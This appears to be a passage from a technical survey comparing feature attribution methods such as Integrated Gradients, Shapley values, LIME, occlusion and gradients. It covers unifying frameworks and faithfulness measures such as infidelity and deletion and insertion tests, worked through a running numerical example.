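Several research groups have written methods from different families as special cases of one formula. The methods then differ only in a few settings, and a measure could evaluate those settings instead of comparing derivatives with coalitions. Early versions covered few methods. Deng and colleagues count six in Lundberg and Lee's additive form and five in the modified gradients of Ancona and colleagues. Three later frameworks cover more of the families. One treats an explanation as a local fit to the model, another as a division of effects between features, and the third as a summary of a statistical decomposition.

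### Explanations as local fits

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, extend the idea behind LIME to eight methods. They treat an explanation as a simple model g that approximates the original model f on altered copies of the input x₀. The best explanation g* is the member of a class G of simple models that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ)]

Here ξ is a random change to the input, drawn from a perturbation distribution that Han and colleagues call the neighbourhood, and E is the average over that distribution. The loss ℓ measures how far g is from f. A loss is valid only if its average is zero exactly when g and f agree on every altered copy. For all eight methods, G consists of linear models, and the coefficients of the best one are the attribution scores.

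The eight methods use two losses, squared error, which compares the outputs of f and g, and gradient matching, which compares their derivatives with respect to ξ. A linear g has the same slope everywhere, so its best slope under gradient matching is the average slope of f.

| Method | How the input changes | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | Normal noise added | Squared error |
| SmoothGrad | Normal noise added | Gradient matching |
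| Gradient | Normal noise added, shrinking to nothing | Gradient matching |
| Integrated Gradients | All features scaled by one random factor from 0 to 1 | Gradient matching |
| Gradient times input | The same, with the factor approaching 1 | Gradient matching |
| LIME | Features switched off at random, with LIME's weights | Squared error |
| KernelSHAP | Features switched off at random, with Shapley weights | Squared error |
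| Occlusion | One feature at a time | Squared error |

The running example, f = 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂² at (1, 1), shows how two very different methods fit this scheme. For Integrated Gradients, scaling both features by the same factor moves the input along the line from the baseline, so the best coefficients are the average slopes along that line, 5 and 4. For KernelSHAP, the weights become infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the fit must match the outputs 9 and 0 exactly, which requires a₁ + a₂ = 9. The other two masks have equal weight, and minimising (3 − a₁)² + (0 − a₂)² under that constraint gives the Shapley values, (6, 3).

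Occlusion fits this form less well. With only one feature present at a time, the outputs are 3 and 0, so an ordinary squared-error fit would give (3, 0). To get the occlusion scores (9, 6), Han and colleagues replace the output in the loss with the drop in output when the feature is removed. This loss is zero at (9, 6), but a linear model with these coefficients predicts 9 for x₁ alone, where f gives 3. By Han and colleagues' own definition, the loss is not valid for a model with joint effects.

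Han and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with LIME. Its fitted model takes a mask of zeros and ones, while the original model may take continuous inputs, so the two are functions of different inputs. They also note that, to their knowledge, LIME implementations do not check the fit on held-out perturbations, although such checks are standard in machine learning, so the explanation can overfit a small sample.

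The framework excludes several well-known methods:

- DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation violate implementation invariance, so their scores can't be a fit to the function.
- Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet, which change how gradients pass through ReLU units, produce maps that earlier theory found to be largely independent of the model. Han and colleagues put Grad-CAM, which scores regions of an image from a network's internal activations, in the same group.
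- Methods that keep only the size of the gradient, as in the image maps of Simonyan and colleagues, can never recover a negative weight.

The list also omits interaction explanations, but the definition can include them. If G contains products of features as well as single features, the Harsanyi dividends reproduce the output on every mask.

### Every linear explanation fails somewhere

Han and colleagues use the shared form to prove a "no free lunch" theorem. Each simple model in G has a worst-case loss, which is its largest loss at any input. Let d be the smallest of these. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, there is another neighbourhood where its loss reaches at least d at some point. To prove this, they take the input where the explanation fits worst and build a neighbourhood from the points on the straight line between x₀ and that input. The explanation's loss at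 that input is at least d, because no model in G has a smaller worst-case loss.

For every linear g, the combination g(1, 1) − g(1, 0) − g(0, 1) + g(0, 0) is zero. For f in the running example, it is 6, because of the 6 joint units. The absolute errors at these four points must therefore sum to at least 6, so every linear explanation of this model has an error of at least 1.5 at one or more of them. The function −1.5 + 6x₁ + 3x₂ achieves this minimum, with an error of exactly 1.5 at each point.

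The theorem is weaker than its name suggests, because it doesn't imply that all explanations are equally good. For example, raising the intercept of the function above by 4 makes it worse at all four points. The theorem also doesn't show that the bad neighbourhood matters to any user, since the proof constructs it to be bad. And when f is a member of G, d is zero and the theorem doesn't rule anything out.

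### Recovering a model that is already simple

Han and colleagues use that last case as their criterion for choosing a method. If the original model belongs to the class of simple models, the explanation should recover it. They call this criterion "model recovery" and describe it as a sanity check.

For continuous features and a linear model, C-LIME, SmoothGrad and the gradient recover the weights. The other five methods return each weight multiplied by the feature's value. In the investment example of Ancona and colleagues, the gradient therefore passes the model recovery test by returning the weights (1.05, 10), while Integrated Gradients fails it by returning the dollars that each investment contributes (105,000, 10,000). The test thus favours methods that measure rates of change over methods that measure contributions, but the shared form does not require this preference.

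Han and colleagues propose fixing this by feeding the fitted model the altered input instead of the scaling factor or mask. Integrated Gradients then no longer multiplies by the input, and gradient times input becomes the plain gradient. Both methods pass, but they no longer measure contributions, and Integrated Gradients loses completeness.

Even the repair may not be enough for methods that switch features on and off. For example, the model sin(πx) outputs 0 at both x = 1 and the baseline x = 0, so LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion all treat it as flat. Han and colleagues therefore recommend the gradient, SmoothGrad, C-LIME or the repaired methods for continuous data, and LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion for binary data. They find none of the eight methods suitable for discrete data with more than two values.

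Experiments tested the theory on two datasets: life expectancy figures from the World Health Organization, with 2,938 observations of 20 features, and 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 24 features. Each experiment explained 100 randomly chosen predictions. Seven of the methods, run from a standard software library, gave nearly the same scores as the corresponding fits. On a linear model of life expectancy, the gradient and SmoothGrad recovered the weights, while LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input recovered weights times inputs. These results confirm the algebra but don't show whether a user should prefer weights to weights times inputs.

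In the third and more informative experiment, Han and colleagues changed the features that each explanation ranked lowest and measured how much a neural network's output changed, with a smaller change indicating a better explanation. Which methods did best depended on how the features were changed. When they set the features to zero, the five methods that return weights times inputs did best, but when they added normal noise, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

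### Dividing independent and joint effects

Deng and colleagues' framework covers fourteen methods but overlaps with the previous one only on gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and the Shapley value. It leaves out LIME, SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and adds DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM (without its last step, which sets negative scores to zero).

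It starts from a Taylor expansion, which writes a smooth function as a sum of powers and products of the features' distances from the baseline. Terms that contain a single feature i add up to its independent effect ψ(i). Terms that contain exactly the features in a set S add up to their joint effect J(S), which Deng and colleagues prove equal to the Harsanyi dividend of S. Each method's score for feature i is then a weighted sum of these effects:

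aᵢ = Σ wᵢⱼ ψ(j) + Σ wᵢₛ J(S)

The first sum runs over all features j and the second over all sets S of two or more features. The weights are the shares of each effect that the method gives to feature i. The running example is already its own expansion around (0, 0), with an independent effect of 3 for x₁ and a joint effect of 6. All the methods below give the 3 units to x₁, so only their treatment of the 6 differs:

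| Method | Share of the 6 for x₁ | Share for x₂ | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | (6, 3) |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/3 | 2/3 | (5, 4) |
| Occlusion | 1 | 1 | (9, 6) |
| Gradient times input | 1 | 2 | (9, 12) |

Integrated Gradients divides each Taylor term among the features in proportion to their exponents, which are 1 and 2 in 6x₁x₂².

Deng and colleagues judge the methods by three principles:

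- Low approximation error: the scores should cover almost all terms of the expansion.
- No unrelated allocation: a feature should receive nothing from an effect in which it has no part.
- Complete allocation: the shares of each effect should add up to the whole effect.

Six methods satisfy all three: the Shapley value, Integrated Gradients, Expected Gradients (which averages Integrated Gradients over many baselines), Deep SHAP (which applies Shapley values layer by layer), and the Rescale and RevealCancel versions of DeepLIFT. Occlusion fails complete allocation because it counts joint effects more than once. Occluding whole image patches also credits each pixel with its neighbours' effects. The αβ version of layer-wise relevance propagation gives some features part of the effect of interactions that do not involve them.

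The principles rule out double counting, but they allow both (5, 4) and (6, 3). Once a method covers every term, they require only that the shares of a joint effect go to the features involved and add up to 1. In the running example, any scores of the form (3 + 6w, 6 − 6w) satisfy the principles. Setting w = 1/3 gives the Integrated Gradients scores, and w = 1/2 gives the Shapley values. Setting w = 1 gives (9, 0), the result of always adding x₁ last, which is as arbitrary as it was under the axioms. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that satisfying the principles does not make an attribution ideal.

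They suggest that the Shapley value may suit image classification better, because Integrated Gradients tends to give bright pixels more of the joint effects. The earlier example, (x₁ + x₂)³ at (1, 2), shows how this happens. Its joint terms are 3x₁²x₂ = 6 and 3x₁x₂² = 12. Integrated Gradients gives x₂ a third of the 6 and two thirds of the 12, or 10 of the total 18, while the Shapley value gives it half of each term, or 9. Integrated Gradients divides each term according to the exponents alone, but the larger feature gets more overall because the term with the higher power of that feature is larger. This behaviour also makes Integrated Gradients satisfy proportionality, which the 2022 comparison of the two methods described as desirable in computer vision, so the two papers draw opposite conclusions about image data from the same property.

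DeepLIFT Rescale and Integrated Gradients have the same weights in the common formula, but they gave different scores for one of the ReLU networks that Sundararajan and colleagues built. This is because the formula for DeepLIFT describes a single layer, and applying a rule layer by layer is not the same as applying it to the whole network. Deng and colleagues therefore left the layer-by-layer methods out of their numerical check. For the other seven methods, the formulas came within 2.7% of the actual scores on small networks trained to read handwritten digits. These networks had smooth units instead of ReLUs, and the check used only the first- and second-order terms. Its baselines were copies of the input with added noise, for which a short expansion is probably more accurate than for a distant baseline such as a black image.

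### Placing methods on a grid

*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2025) combines the value functions of the Shapley literature with functional ANOVA, a statistical technique that splits a function into a constant, a part for each feature, a part for each pair of features, and so on. The part for a set is the value of that set minus the parts for all smaller sets inside it. With a single baseline, these parts are the effects that Deng and colleagues obtain from the Taylor expansion.

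Their framework places a method by three choices. One is the value function, which can be the baseline, marginal or conditional one. Another is how far joint effects enter the score:

- a pure effect is what the feature adds when all others are absent, so it contains no joint effects
- a full effect is what it adds when all others are present, so it contains every joint effect the feature has a part in
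- a partial effect, such as the Shapley value, contains a share of each joint effect

The remaining choice is whether the score describes a single feature, the total influence of a group, or the interaction within a group. For the pair in the running example, the total influence is 9 and the interaction is 6. Fumagalli and colleagues apply the same scheme to explanations of a model's overall behaviour.

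The running example shows how much these choices matter. With the earlier data, in which x₁ and x₂ are always equal, the scores for (x₁, x₂) at (1, 1) are:

| Value function | Pure | Partial (Shapley) | Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | (3, 0) | (6, 3) | (9, 6) |
| Marginal | (1.5, 0) | (3, 1.5) | (4.5, 3) |
| Conditional | (4.5, 4.5) | (2.25, 2.25) | (0, 0) |

Occlusion is the full effect with a baseline. Under the conditional rule, each feature reveals the other, so the pure effects are equal, and the full effects are zero because removing one feature changes nothing. The marginal and conditional rules agree if the features are independent, and for a linear model the marginal rule agrees with a baseline set at the features' averages.

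Fumagalli and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with four correlated features, one of which had no influence on the target. At a correlation of 0.9, the conditional rule gave all four features, including the irrelevant one, equally high pure effects, while the full effects were small.

The amount of interaction included can change a score's sign. In one example, a language model trained to rate film reviews processed the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The word "but" had a negative pure effect and positive partial and full effects, because it raised the rating in combination with "bad" and with "enjoyable". A reader who saw only one of these scores could misjudge the others.

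Deng and colleagues' verdict on gradient times input needs correcting in light of the grid, because which principle the method violates depends on where the function is expanded. They hold that the method uses only first-order terms, and therefore fails on approximation error but passes complete allocation. However, their proof expands the model around the input, not the baseline. Around the baseline, the first-order terms of the running example would give (3, 0), not the actual scores (9, 12). Fumagalli and colleagues show that the method counts each term once for every power of the feature, so x₂² counts twice, and they label its use of interactions "more than full". On this reading, the method includes every term but allocates 21 units instead of 9, so it fails on complete allocation rather than approximation error.

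Like the principles, the grid doesn't separate Integrated Gradients from the single-baseline Shapley value. Both count as partial effects with a baseline, even though they divide joint effects differently. Fumagalli and colleagues say that their framework does not fully cover LIME, which weights perturbations by distance, or some gradient methods, which treat terms within one effect differently. They don't name a best cell. In their guide, practitioners decide whether to explain one prediction or the whole model, whether to score single features, groups or interactions, how to fill in absent features, and how much of the joint effects to include. The amount of computation also matters, because a pure or full effect of one feature needs two values of v, while an exact partial effect can need all 2ⁿ.

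### Does a shared form supply a shared standard?

There is a good case that a shared mathematical form helps in comparing methods from different families. Once an analyst has chosen the perturbations and the loss, the best explanation under Han and colleagues' definition can be calculated, and scores from any other method can be evaluated with the same loss. This makes the target explicit, which axioms written for separate families do not. The shared form also explains some of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues observed. The gradient agrees with SmoothGrad because both are based on added noise, and gradient times input agrees with Integrated Gradients because both are based on scaling. Some faults can also be identified whatever the user's purpose, such as giving a feature credit for an interaction in which it has no part.

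The difficulty is that the settings left open are the very things on which the methods disagree. In Han and colleagues' framework, each method is the best fit for its own perturbations and loss, so the form alone cannot rank them. A recent result shows how little a common form demands. Fanale (2026), in *GRALIS*, uses the Riesz representation theorem, a standard result about linear functions, to show that every additive, linear and continuous attribution has the form

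φᵢ = ∫ w(q) Δᵢ(q) dμ(q)

Here q indexes comparisons, such as sets of present features or points on a path, Δᵢ(q) is what feature i contributes in comparison q, and w(q) is the comparison's weight. The form covers SHAP, Integrated Gradients and LIME, but not standard Grad-CAM, whose last step is not linear. The comparisons and weights can differ between features. The rule that always adds x₁ last also has this form, with all the weight on a single comparison for each feature. A method can have this form without satisfying completeness, as does a new method that Fanale builds by combining Shapley weights with gradients along a path. For models in which no feature appears with a power above 1, this method divides only 1/k of any joint effect of k features among them. In the study-room classifier, where a book, a desk and a lamp together add 2, the three would receive a total of only 2/3.

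Each framework needed some further standard to reach a verdict, and the verdicts differ:

| Method | Recovers a linear model of continuous features (Han and colleagues) | Three allocation principles (Deng and colleagues) | Joint effects included (Fumagalli and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Yes | Not covered | Not placed |
| Gradient times input | No | Fails one | More than full |
| Integrated Gradients | No | Passes all | Partial |
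| Shapley value | No | Passes all | Partial |
| Occlusion | No | Fails one | Full |
| LIME | No | Not covered | Not fully covered |

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value satisfy all of Deng and colleagues' principles but fail Han and colleagues' criterion, because the principles concern how to divide a change in output and the criterion concerns slopes. The Taylor expansion does not determine the principles, and they can change even within one framework. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the framework, also had three principles, but one required an unbiased choice of baseline. That principle could favour Expected Gradients, which uses many baselines, over Integrated Gradients, which uses one. Both methods satisfy the 2023 list, which omits that principle.

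Sarpong and Commey reach a similar view by sorting methods by value function, reference input, path, perturbation distribution and conservation rule. They hold that scores have meaning only relative to these choices, and propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them. Reporting the choices makes a comparison honest, but researchers still need a way to decide which ones to make.

A shared form still leaves users to choose a method, but it makes the choice easier because they can base it on which changes to the input an explanation should account for. Users can often decide this, while few could say whether coalitions are better than derivatives. For example, a loan applicant who wants to know whether paying off a little debt would help needs an explanation that fits small changes. A bank that wants to know how much a refusal depended on the applicant's payment history needs one that fits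 the removal of a whole feature.

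## What happens when every family is scored by prediction error?

An additive explanation implies predictions about the model's output. If an explanation of a loan decision gives payment history a score of 4 and income a score of 2, then removing both features should lower the output by 6. An analyst can remove them, run the model again and compare the actual drop with 6. The test doesn't depend on how a method computes its scores, so it applies to gradients, Shapley values and LIME coefficients. Several measures use this comparison, but they differ in which input changes they include and how they combine the errors.

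### From completeness to infidelity

Completeness tests only one prediction, the effect of setting all features to the baseline at once. Ancona and colleagues extended the test to smaller sets with a property called Sensitivity-n. A method satisfies it if, for every set S of n features,

Σ aᵢ = f(x) − f(x with the features in S at zero)

where aᵢ is the attribution score of feature i and the sum runs over the features in S. Occlusion satisfies Sensitivity-1 by construction. With a zero baseline, complete methods satisfy Sensitivity-n when n is the total number of features.

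In the running example, f = 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂² at (1, 1), no scores can satisfy both Sensitivity-1 and Sensitivity-2. Sensitivity-1 requires the scores (9, 6), which sum to 15, while Sensitivity-2 requires scores that sum to 9. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they studied satisfy Sensitivity-n for every n only if the model behaves linearly. One number per feature cannot represent joint effects, whereas the Harsanyi dividends predict the effect of every removal exactly.

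Ancona and colleagues therefore measured how nearly each method satisfies the property. For each n, they drew 100 random sets of features and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the actual drops in output. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, define a similar measure, now known as faithfulness correlation, for one chosen set size and any baseline:

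corr(Σ aᵢ, f(x) − f(x with the features in S at the baseline))

The correlation is computed over sets S of the chosen size. Testing every such set is rarely possible, since 20 features already form 38,760 sets of six. *VARSHAP* (2025), for example, used sets of six and 100 runs.

Correlation ignores some large errors. Adding 100 to every score raises the sum for every set of n features by the same amount, 100n, so the correlation across those sets doesn't change. For single features in the running example, occlusion (9, 6), LIME (7, 4) and the Shapley value (6, 3) all have a correlation of 1. Scores of (109, 106) would too. Correlation also can't test completeness, because only one set contains all the features and a correlation needs at least two sets.

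Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, replaced the correlation with a mean squared error and allowed any kind of change to the input. Their measure, infidelity, is

INFD = E[(Σ Iᵢrᵢ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]

Here I is a random change subtracted from the input, rᵢ is the score of feature i expressed as a rate of change, and E is the average over the perturbation distribution. The sum is the drop in the model's output the explanation predicts, and the inner bracket is the actual drop. Lower infidelity is better. The change can move all features to the baseline, remove a random set of them, or add noise. Infidelity is in squared units of the output, so multiplying a model's output by 10 multiplies its infidelity by 100. Infidelity can therefore rank explanations of the same model, but comparing values between models means little.

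### Converting between rates and contributions

The formula multiplies each score by the change in the feature, which only makes sense if the score is a rate. In the earlier investment example, the gradient of 1.05 correctly predicts that removing the first investment of $100,000 reduces final capital by $105,000. The Integrated Gradients score is already a contribution of 105,000, so multiplying it by 100,000 gives a predicted loss of $10.5 billion. This error comes entirely from the units. Dividing a contribution by the feature's distance from its baseline converts it to a rate, here 1.05, and multiplying a rate by that distance converts it to a contribution.

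The division fails when a feature already has its baseline value, such as a black pixel when the baseline is all black. For tests that remove pixels, Yeh and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring contributions directly, so the predicted drop is the sum of the removed pixels' scores.

Conversion puts the scores in the same units, but they still measure different things. Yeh and colleagues recommend comparing methods that measure rates separately from methods that measure contributions. A user who needs to choose between the two kinds still has to compare them, and the result then depends on the size of the changes.

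### The best explanation depends on the changes

For a given perturbation distribution, the explanation with the least infidelity is the solution of a regression. It fits the real drops in output to the changes in the features, with no intercept:

r* = E[IIᵀ]⁻¹ E[I × (f(x) − f(x − I))]

Here IIᵀ is the table of products of every pair of changes, and the formula applies when this table has an inverse. Yeh and colleagues show that particular distributions lead to well-known methods, after conversion where necessary:

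| Change to the input | Explanation with the least infidelity |
|---|---|
| All features to the baseline at once | Any complete method |
| One feature by a vanishingly small step | Gradient |
| One feature to its baseline | Occlusion |
| Random sets of features to the baseline, with Shapley weights | Shapley value |

The first three results are easy to derive. If the only change sets every feature to the baseline, there is one drop in the model's output to predict, and any scores that sum to that drop predict it exactly. If each change affects only one feature, each score can exactly match the drop that feature causes. This drop is the occlusion score when the feature is fully removed, and when the change is a tiny step, dividing the drop by the step gives the derivative.

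The Shapley value is only a limit of the best scores, because no probability distribution can include the infinite Shapley weight for removing all the features. In the running example, if removing both features is 100 times as likely as removing either one alone, the best scores are about (6.01, 3.01). They approach the Shapley values, (6, 3), as that ratio grows.

Other complete scores are limits of the same kind. If removing x₂ alone is twice as likely as removing x₁ alone, the limit is (5, 4), the Integrated Gradients scores. Other ratios give every complete division between (3, 6) and (9, 0), including some that nobody would defend, so being optimal for some distribution is only a weak reason to prefer a score.

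LIME is only roughly optimal for infidelity, though *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes it as optimal for that measure too. With the LIME weights from the running example, the scores with the least infidelity are (7.5, 4.5), not LIME's (7, 4). LIME's intercept lets its fitted output at the input be 25/3, while infidelity measures all changes from the real output of 9.

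### The running example under three tests

Removing x₁ lowers the output by 9, removing x₂ lowers it by 6, and removing both lowers it by 9. LIME's scores of 7 and 4 are each 2 too low for the single removals, so its mean squared error on them is 4. For removing both, LIME predicts a drop of 7 + 4 = 11, which is 2 too high, so the squared error is again 4.

A third test moves one feature by a tiny step. All the errors shrink towards zero as the step does, so the table shows the squared errors divided by the square of the step. The correct rates are 9 and 12, and LIME's error is (2² + 8²)/2 = 34. Both features are 1 away from the baseline, so converting between rates and contributions doesn't change any numbers here.

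| Method | Scores | One feature removed | Both removed | One tiny step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | (9, 6) | 0 | 36 | 18 |
| LIME | (7, 4) | 4 | 4 | 34 |
| Shapley value | (6, 3) | 9 | 0 | 45 |
| Integrated Gradients | (5, 4) | 10 | 0 | 40 |
| Gradient, gradient times input | (9, 12) | 18 | 144 | 0 |

The gradient has the lowest error for tiny steps and the highest for removals. The Shapley value ties for the lowest error when both features are removed and has the highest for tiny steps. All of these errors are calculated correctly, but each column would support a different recommendation.

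Scores also depend on small details of the procedure, such as rescaling. Yeh and colleagues multiplied each explanation by the factor that minimized its error before scoring it. In the running example, this reduces the error for single removals from 9 to 0.9 for the Shapley value and from 10 to 0.44 for Integrated Gradients, which reverses their order. When both features are removed, rescaling gives every method in the table a perfect score, so the score no longer tests completeness.

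The same dependence appears in image experiments. Yeh and colleagues removed random squares of pixels and averaged the infidelity over 50 images per dataset:

| Explanation | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.38 | 15.99 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.88 | 16.03 |
| KernelSHAP | 1.20 | 5.78 |
| Explanation fitted to this test | 0.46 | 2.27 |

The last row is best by design. KernelSHAP's lead over the gradient methods is also unsurprising, because it too switches off sets of pixels. The gradient would do better in a test with small noise. *FRInGe* (2026), which presents a variant of Integrated Gradients, estimates infidelity from 50 draws of normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.02. In the running example, noise of that size gives an infidelity of about 0.00004 for the gradient and about 0.032 for Integrated Gradients, roughly 800 times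 as much.

The true explanation, read directly from a model's own structure, may not have the lowest prediction error. *Quantifying Explainability in NLP and Analyzing Algorithms for Performance-Explainability Tradeoff* (2021) tested two interpretable text classifiers on 100 documents with added noise. For logistic regression, the infidelity of the true explanation fell between those of LIME and SHAP. For an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, the true explanation did slightly worse than both. This can happen because the height of a curve at one point is the feature's true contribution, but it need not predict how the curve responds to noise around that point.

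### Choosing the changes to suit the purpose

One reply is to choose the perturbation distribution before comparing the methods, based on the explanation's purpose. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) divide a measure such as infidelity into the comparisons it makes, the rule that assesses each comparison, and the rule that combines the results. They argue that the setting in which people use the explanation has to justify these choices.

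For example, Yeh and colleagues ran a user study with two classifiers trained on images that had a bird or frog in one half and a caption in the other. One classifier relied on the picture and the other on the caption. Sixteen participants looked at explanations and guessed which half the model had used. The perturbations that matched this question removed the left or right half of the image. The explanation fitted to these perturbations had an infidelity of 0, and participants who saw it were right 88% of the time. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, infidelity ranged from 0.35 to 0.55 and participants' accuracy from 47% to 53%.

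Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human judgment. The evidence is thin, since there were only 32 answers per explanation, and with three of the four explanations people were right about 50% of the time, as expected from guessing. The study does show the benefit of matching the test to the task. With two perturbations, infidelity depends only on the total score of each half, which is what the participants needed to compare.

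Most purposes are less specific. A bank may want an explanation that predicts the effect of removing whole features, but that purpose doesn't determine how often the test should remove one feature and how often several. Let q be the probability of removing both features in the running example, with the rest divided equally between the single removals. The errors are then 36q for occlusion, 4 for LIME and 9(1 − q) for the Shapley value. Occlusion has the lowest error if q is below 1/9, LIME if q is between 1/9 and 5/9, and the Shapley value if q is above 5/9. The bank would need a reason to prefer one of these ranges.

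If the purpose determines the whole distribution, there is little reason to choose among existing methods, because the regression gives the best scores directly. But the regression needs a lot of computation and memory. Yeh and colleagues used 20,000 sampled perturbations to calculate their fitted explanations, and on large photographs they had to score two-by-two blocks of pixels to save memory.

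### Reporting a profile

An analyst who can't justify a single distribution can report the errors for many. The correlation curves of Ancona and colleagues are an early example, covering set sizes from one feature to about 80% of them. Occlusion did best on the smallest sets, but in every experiment its correlation fell steadily as the sets grew. Ancona and colleagues prefer Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT or layer-wise relevance propagation for capturing the joint effects of larger sets. On film reviews, a very shallow network behaved almost linearly, and all the methods had nearly the same high correlation at almost every set size.

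A score at one set size can mislead readers about how much two methods differ, and a profile of scores across sizes can prevent this. *A Formal Methodological Framework for Auditing Robustness and Fidelity in Explainable AI* (2026) deleted the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest and calculated a fidelity score for each number of deletions. For a neural network, LIME scored 0.984 and SHAP 0.839 with three features deleted, but with 82 deleted they scored 0.734 and 0.735, which is almost no difference.

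Profiles also show when a method is worse than others across a range of uses. In the running example, gradient times input has larger errors than occlusion and LIME on both removal tests, so it is a worse choice than either for someone who cares only about removals. But occlusion, LIME and the Shapley value each beat the other two on at least one test. Ranking these three requires weighting the tests, which still means choosing a perturbation distribution.

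### Testing on changes that no method was fitted to

Han and colleagues found that LIME implementations lack held-out checks. An analyst could also apply these checks to every method, so that none scores best merely because the test repeats the way the method was constructed.

*Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) scored several versions of a surrogate on held-out real observations. Standard LIME's mean squared disagreement with the original model was 0.01718, against 0.00642 for a version that built its perturbations from real data. An anomaly detector flagged 35.9% of standard LIME's perturbations as unusual, compared with 10.1% of the real observations. This suggests that standard LIME fits its surrogate partly to inputs unlike those the model meets in use. But the two versions differed in both the spread and the construction of their perturbations, so the experiment doesn't isolate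 the cause of the gap in disagreement.

The test was much less useful for separating the better surrogates. Five versions built from real data had disagreements between 0.00641 and 0.00658, although their coefficients differed more. A user who reads the coefficients as importance would get different explanations from surrogates with almost the same score.

Testing on changes that no method was built for is not neutral between families either. In the running example, moving a single feature halfway to its baseline is such a change. Occlusion and the gradient both predict the effect of changing x₁ exactly, because the output is linear in x₁. If x₂ moves a fraction s of the way to its baseline, the gradient's error is 6s² and occlusion's is 6s(1 − s). The two methods tie at s = 1/2. The gradient has the smaller error for smaller steps and occlusion for larger ones, and occlusion is exact at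 full removal. An unfamiliar test therefore still favors the methods whose own changes are most like it, as the no free lunch theorem of Han and colleagues would suggest.

### Why stability is not enough

Stability scores appear to avoid the choice of perturbations because they don't compare the explanation with the model's output. They measure how much the scores change when the input changes slightly. Yeh and colleagues define max-sensitivity as

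SENS = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖

where Φ(x) is the list of attribution scores at input x, the bars measure the distance between two lists, and y ranges over all inputs within a chosen distance of x. Lower values mean a more stable explanation. Such scores remain common beside faithfulness scores, for example in *VARSHAP* and *Rethinking Robustness* (2025).

A method that returned (1, 1) for every input would have a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible value, without using the model at all. An accurate method can't match this on a curved model. In the running example, the gradient is (9, 12) at (1, 1) and (10.26, 13.2) at (1, 1.1). A stability score penalises this difference even though it correctly reflects a change in the model's slopes. Bhatt and colleagues compare only neighbouring inputs with the same model output, which avoids penalising some justified changes, but the constant explanation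 still scores better.

Instability in an attribution is sometimes a fault. Yeh and colleagues construct a model whose gradient is (1, 0) at (20, 11.9) and (0, 1) at (20, 12.1), although the output rises only from 16 to 16.1. Over larger distances, the output roughly follows the average of the two features. Increasing the second feature from 11.9 to 15.9 raises the output by 2, while the gradient at the starting point predicts no change. Averaging the gradient over a wide area gives about (0.5, 0.5), which is more stable and predicts the rise of 2.

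Smoothing can therefore improve both max-sensitivity and infidelity, up to a point. On handwritten digits, SmoothGrad reduced the gradient's max-sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. When Yeh and colleagues averaged over a wider area, max-sensitivity kept falling, but infidelity fell and then rose. Subhash and colleagues accordingly recommend maximising stability only among explanations that are already faithful enough. Deciding which explanations qualify again requires choosing perturbations.

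## Do removal tests treat the families fairly?

Removal tests don't require converting between rates and contributions, because they use only the order in which an explanation ranks the features. The analyst deletes the features from most to least important, or restores them in that order, and tracks how the model's output changes. Gradients, Shapley values and LIME coefficients all give an order, so the same test works for every method that scores single features. The two best-known removal tests, deletion and insertion, are also the most popular faithfulness measures for image classifiers. But the analyst has to choose what replaces a deleted feature, and each choice favors some methods over others.

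### Deleting and restoring features in order

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced both tests in 2018, together with RISE, a method that scores pixels by averaging a model's output over many random masks. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, set out the calculation for images, and it works the same way for any input with N features:

1. Sort the features by attribution score, highest first.
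2. For each k from 1 to N, replace the top k features of the input (deletion), or restore the top k features to a blank input (insertion).
3. Run the model on each altered input and record the output.
4. Average the N outputs. This average is the area under the curve of output against k.

If an explanation ranks the most important features first, the model's output falls early in deletion and rises early in insertion. Lower deletion scores and higher insertion scores are therefore better.

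The running example, f = 3x₁ + 6x₁x₂² at (1, 1), has only two possible orders. With zeros as the replacement, the results are:

| Order | Outputs in deletion | Deletion score | Outputs in insertion | Insertion score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, then x₂ | 0, 0 | 0 | 3, 9 | 6 |
| x₂, then x₁ | 3, 0 | 1.5 | 0, 9 | 4.5 |

Integrated Gradients, occlusion, the Shapley value and LIME all rank x₁ first, so they tie for the best result on both tests. The gradient and gradient times input rank x₂ first and do worse. Scores of (9, 0) or (100, −91) would also tie for best, because both tests depend only on the order of the scores. Neither test can distinguish the Shapley scores (6, 3) from the Integrated Gradients scores (5, 4), but infidelity can. Ties are rarer with more features, since ten features can be ranked in 3,628,800 ways.

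Comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which are common for text, apply the same idea at one fixed number of features k:

- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the top k features), where higher is better
- sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the top k features), where lower is better

With k = 1, an explanation that ranks x₁ first has a comprehensiveness of 9 − 0 = 9 and a sufficiency of 9 − 3 = 6. The opposite order gives 6 and 9.

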